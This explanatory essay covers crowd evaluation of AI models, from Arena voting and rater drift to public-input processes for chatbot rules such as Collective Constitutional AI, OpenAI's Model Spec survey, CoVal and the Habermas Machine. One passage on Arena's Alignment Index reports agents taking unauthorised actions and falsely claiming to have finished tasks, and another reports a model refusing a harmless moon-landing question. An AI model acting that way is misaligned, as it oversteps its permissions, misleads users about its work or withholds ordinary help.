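3D Arena, a smaller site where people compare AI-generated 3D objects, provides some data on how concentrated open votes are. *3D Arena* (2025) reports that 8,096 users cast 123,243 votes, with a median of 8 each, and that 3.7% of users cast more than 50. The paper concludes that the site doesn't depend on a few "super voters", but based on the published figures, those 3.7%, about 300 people, could have cast anywhere from about an eighth to about two-thirds of all votes. On Taobao, by comparison, 1% of jurors cast more than 70% of the votes.

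Some projects choose their voters more carefully. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models on questions about scientific literature, began with 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. Others keep voting open but check whether voters are paying attention. *RSI Arena* (2026) counted a vote only if the person had enough time to read both answers, and 1,319 of 1,444 ordinary votes in its second stage passed its checks. Voters who pass such checks may still differ from the people who will use the model.

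### Voters become harder to please

People's standards can also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. But among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend.

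The researchers think better models raised people's expectations. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The data identify voters only by network address, which several people can share. They also contain no prompts, so the researchers used difficulty and subject labels to rule out harder questions as the cause. The rise remained after they adjusted for these labels.

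A thumbs-down also judges a single answer rather than comparing two. If ChatGPT's users become pickier in the same way, an unchanged model will collect more thumbs-down clicks, and a developer that combines clicks from several years will mix different standards. Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models in the voting as a reference. When they estimated each month's change in harshness from votes on other models and subtracted it, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

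### Arena in 2026

Arena now sells evaluations to the companies that it ranks. This service brings in $100 million a year at the current rate, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Arena's customers benefit from a ranking that the public trusts, but each would also like to rank higher. This is a conflict of interest, though not evidence that Arena has favoured anyone. Yupp, a rival that also tried to sell users' feedback to AI companies, closed in March 2026 despite having attracted more than 1.3 million users, according to *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (IT之家, 2026).

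In July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of past votes to judge new models within an hour. Arena labels these scores and updates them once enough people have voted. To test the method, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April and used it to score models released later. The resulting ranking correlated at more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. This is strong evidence that AutoEval predicts what Arena's voters prefer.

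Arena has also added measures that depend less on whether people like an answer. Its *Product Changelog* lists a ranking introduced in July that takes factual accuracy into account, and an Alignment Index introduced in October. The index uses real sessions with AI agents to measure how often the agents take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. A user who believes a false report of success may give the agent a thumbs-up, but checking what the agent did could reveal the failure.

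## Public input on the rules for AI behaviour

Arena's visitors and ChatGPT's users judge one answer at a time. A developer can also ask people to judge the rules behind the answers, such as whether a chatbot should give direct advice about family disputes. One rule can shape thousands of answers, and anyone can read and object to it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) counts this as an advantage over the opaque choices of paid raters. But people who agree on a rule may disagree about what it requires. Most people want a chatbot to be helpful and honest, for example, but they may disagree about how it should answer someone who is thinking of lending money to an unreliable brother.

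In research on crowdsourced dispute resolution, Dimov sets out fifteen criteria for a fair procedure, several of which also apply to such consultations. The people who decide should have no stake in the outcome. The organisers should explain the procedure precisely enough for others to repeat it, let participants present any kind of information, and give reasons for decisions. Different people should hear any appeal. The fit is imperfect because Dimov had disputes between two parties in mind, whereas a chatbot's rules affect millions of people who never took part in choosing them.

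### Recruiting a public and collecting its rules

In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation, which read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

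The project built on Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written list of principles called a constitution. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human comparisons in part of the training, so changing the principles changes the training signal. The Collective Intelligence Project argues in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that written principles also make democratic oversight easier.

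*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to have read news about generative AI in the previous four months and discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. The researchers added this condition because pilots without it had attracted nonsense. They thought it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of a product is a much weaker condition than having recently read about the technology and discussed it. People who never talk about AI had no say, though they may still have to deal with a chatbot when they contact their bank.

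The researchers started the discussion with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on Polis, an online platform for large discussions, and could add statements after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person.

Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. The researchers excluded a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because the model couldn't report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023, but an AI agent that can send emails could contact the police, and people disagree about whether it should.

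Huang and colleagues doubt that their opening example statements made much difference, because participants' own statements soon outnumbered them. However, in pilots without examples, people were often confused and proposed rules outside the project's scope. The examples therefore influenced participants by teaching them what a rule should look like, even if few people voted on the examples.

### Agreement in both opinion groups

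Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that would agree and multiplied the two shares. Like bridging on Community Notes, this method favours statements that both groups support.

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A rule that everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller group support has about 87% support overall, but scores 1 × 0.6, or 0.60. A rule with 86% support in each group scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. Only the second rule would have made the final list, where the lowest qualifying score was 0.723, even though it has slightly fewer supporters. A rule that both groups support equally needs about 85% support in each to qualify.

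The researchers set that cutoff by taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This made the two lists easier to compare, but it was not based on any theory of how much agreement a rule needs. A shorter or longer list would have represented the participants just as well.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose 5% of participants are blind and all of them reject a rule that everyone else supports. If the blind participants are spread evenly across the two groups, the rule scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily.

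Selecting for agreement also leaves out the statements that most divide people. Huang and colleagues conclude from the votes that participants mostly agreed on how chatbots should behave, but they probably agreed partly because the statements were so general. One of the resulting principles tells the model to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", which is too general for anyone to oppose and doesn't resolve any disagreement.

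### From statements to principles

Staff turned the selected statements into a constitution by hand. Three people independently merged similar statements, so that an idea wouldn't gain weight merely because several participants had submitted it, and then settled their differences by discussion. Anthropic's own constitution does repeat ideas, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times. In the public version, a rule that nearly everyone supported counted the same as one that barely qualified.

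Staff also had to reword each statement as an instruction for choosing between two answers, because the training method required a comparison. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which moderators changed to a rule that the AI should never sexually harass users. Participants had voted on an absolute ban, but the final principle was to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users", which only compares answers and depends on how users would view them.

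The finished list didn't rank the principles. Two of them were to be as truthful as possible and to promote good mental health, but an honest answer about a poor medical prognosis may not promote good mental health. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

### How the resulting model differed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

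The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness, but they rated the standard model 22 points higher on harmlessness, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper describes this difference as only just statistically significant and treats the models as equivalent overall. It also labels the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

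When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But the public model declined political opinion questions more often, so its answers resembled those of Americans across the political spectrum slightly less, by two to three percentage points. The lower resemblance isn't necessarily a failure, because participants had asked for impartiality, and a model can't match their opinions when it doesn't give any.

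These differences fit the two constitutions, but the researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that this was still unresolved. The moon landing question also came from a set of prompts that two of the researchers had written to bring out differences.

The experiment appears to have had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. The company's model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, mentions one principle taken from the experiment, which encourages respect for disability rights.

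### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people to judge answers, then inferred from their judgments which of the rules they would change. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had to be able to read English. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the method.

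Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. For each prompt, they ranked four answers and explained their ranking. They didn't have to read the Model Spec, which is long, and their rankings showed what they wanted in particular cases. But somebody else had to work out the general rule behind their choices.

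To find disagreements, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80% of the time. Some of this agreement may not reflect support for the Model Spec, because the model had earlier learned from data on human preferences and could have matched participants partly by predicting what people like. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Participants and the model differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

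OpenAI then drafted changes in two ways. An AI model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to those of participants. Separately, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But reading every response by hand would be impractical with many more participants.

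Staff reviewed the proposals and decided which to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) give matching accounts of three decisions:

| Proposal | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is acceptable whatever its topic | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
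| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Refused | It could enable large-scale targeting of individuals |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It needed more research and product work |

The previous rule already allowed general persuasive content that didn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording kept that limit and clarified that the content could concern a specific politician, party or campaign. The change was modest, and the company rejected or postponed the two changes that would have altered its practice more.

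A good argument supports the refusal. Someone who ranks one tailored political message can judge whether it is useful, but can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. OpenAI makes this point about its own study, which asked for individual preferences without asking people to consider wider effects. But a company could use the same argument against almost any result it disliked. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

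### What happened to the deferred proposal

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He defended the decision after it drew criticism, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

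One serious objection to OpenAI's plan to allow adult content was that its system for predicting users' ages had an error rate above 10%, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). If that rate applied to minors, the system would treat more than 100,000 of every million minors as adults. Investors were also alarmed that another company's chatbot, Grok, had generated illegal sexual images of children. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the feature still had no launch date in September.

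Participants in the 2025 survey had ranked answers without weighing the safety of children or the risk of emotional dependence. They supported letting consenting adults read erotica, but this was little evidence of whether OpenAI could keep the material from everyone else. The case shows why a developer might not want to be bound by such a survey, and that staff, advisers and investors could change the company's course in ways that survey participants could not.

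### Criteria written by the crowd

In January 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). It used a part of the 2025 survey in which participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could write their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. It has two versions, one that keeps conflicting criteria and one that keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt.

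The full version weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants didn't see the criteria that others wrote, so each written criterion has only its author's rating. A criterion that its author rated 10 therefore counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. If a developer trained models on these scores, participants would have a reason to exaggerate their ratings.

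The shorter version avoids this problem but depends more on editing. An AI model and human reviewers merged the criteria and removed conflicts, and the researchers acknowledge that the result often favours the dominant views among participants. Some conflicts also remained. For a parent who wanted help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one criterion required a neutral tone without personal opinions. Another required the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which some religious parents would regard as taking a side.

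To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were better at predicting the crowd's combined ranking, which they matched on about three-quarters of pairs.

CoVal makes disagreements easier to inspect, but it didn't give participants more power. Hitzig and colleagues say the criteria represent participants' views, not OpenAI's. They present high scores as a sign of agreement with the crowd rather than a goal models should always pursue.

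### The Habermas Machine

Anthropic's participants voted and OpenAI's participants ranked answers, but neither group could revise a text together. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a way for groups to do this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who studied how people can reach agreement through reasoned discussion.

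Small groups in the United Kingdom considered political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. Each member privately wrote an opinion. A language model then drafted several statements for the group, and a reward model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to select the best drafts. Members rated these drafts and wrote criticisms, which the system used to write revised statements for a final vote.

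Participants preferred the system's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants who could earn a bonus for writing popular statements, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional. Group members' views also moved closer together after the process.

Convergence isn't always an improvement. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief can endorse a well-written statement of it. Members also never speak to one another, whereas a good mediator may help opponents understand each other even if they never agree. Selecting statements for predicted approval can also favour vague wording, as a bridging reward can. Members can criticise a draft, which gives them some protection if they notice the vagueness.

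The experiments concerned public policy, but a developer could use the same procedure to draft rules for AI behaviour. It would suit cases like the sexual harassment principle, where participants could have objected to turning a ban into a comparison.

### Five questions for each process

The table compares the three main processes on the points that matter most for fairness.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 survey | Habermas Machine |
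|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda? | Staff wrote the first statements, and participants added more | Staff chose the prompts | Researchers chose the questions |
| Who could take part? | US adults who followed news about AI | English readers in 19 countries | People in the United Kingdom |
| Who resolved conflicts between rules or views? | The model, case by case | OpenAI's staff | The system drafted compromises, and members voted on them |
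| Who gave reasons? | Voters gave none | Participants explained their rankings, and OpenAI explained its refusals | Members explained their opinions and criticisms |
| Could anyone appeal? | No appeal to an independent body | No appeal to an independent body | Members could criticise a draft once before the final vote |

Anthropic's process gave participants the most control over the agenda, because they could propose rules that staff had not thought of. OpenAI's process did better at collecting participants' reasons. Without those, the staff who merged Anthropic's statements had to infer what participants meant from the wording alone. The Habermas Machine came closest to offering an appeal, but the same system wrote and revised the first draft, whereas Dimov recommends that appeals go to people who took no part in the original decision.

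OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) has since explained more fully how the company uses a hierarchy of instructions to handle conflicts between rules. Hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb, override any user request. Most other rules are defaults, which users or developers can change. If somebody asks ChatGPT to insult them as a joke, the request normally outweighs the default against abuse. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders can send comments but have no vote.

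### Advisory or binding input

The strongest reason to leave final decisions with the developer is that it knows more about the consequences. Participants in OpenAI's survey couldn't have known how often ChatGPT would mistake a child for an adult. The developer also has to make the rules work together, and it will get much of the blame if a popular rule causes harm.

Sample size is a weaker objection, because a random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of only about three percentage points. The larger problem is who can enter the sample, since doubling the number of English readers wouldn't reveal what people who don't read English want. Manipulation is also a concern. Nobody had much reason to infiltrate an advisory survey, but organised groups would have reason to influence a binding vote on political content, and the recruitment campaigns on Wikipedia show that they will try.

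The argument for binding input is also strong. Dimov's criteria require decision-makers to be independent, and a company that sets the rules for its own chatbot is not independent. One of the Model Spec's stated goals is to maintain OpenAI's licence to operate, a legitimate business concern that does not always match the public interest. When input is only advisory, a company can adopt the proposals that suit it and still claim public support for the whole document. Dimov also cites evidence that people consider an outcome fairer when they reach it themselves than when a third party imposes it.

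A binding vote wouldn't guarantee fairness, however. Dimov suggests that a procedure should adopt the ethical standards of most of the crowd, which would do little to protect people the majority is willing to treat badly. A vote on a general rule may also barely constrain the developer. Even if Anthropic had promised to follow every public principle, it would still have had wide discretion over what "most respectful" meant in training.

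One compromise would build on OpenAI's distinction between hard rules and defaults. A public vote could decide some defaults, such as whether a chatbot should recommend for or against the loan to a brother when the user hasn't said which kind of answer they want. A bad default would do limited harm, and users who disliked it could ask for something else. The developer would keep its veto over hard rules but would have to publish its reasons whenever it rejected a proposal with broad support.

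An independent panel could then review those reasons. It would need the power to send a decision back and access to evidence that companies often keep private, such as test results for age prediction. Without that evidence, it could check only whether the company's explanation sounded plausible.
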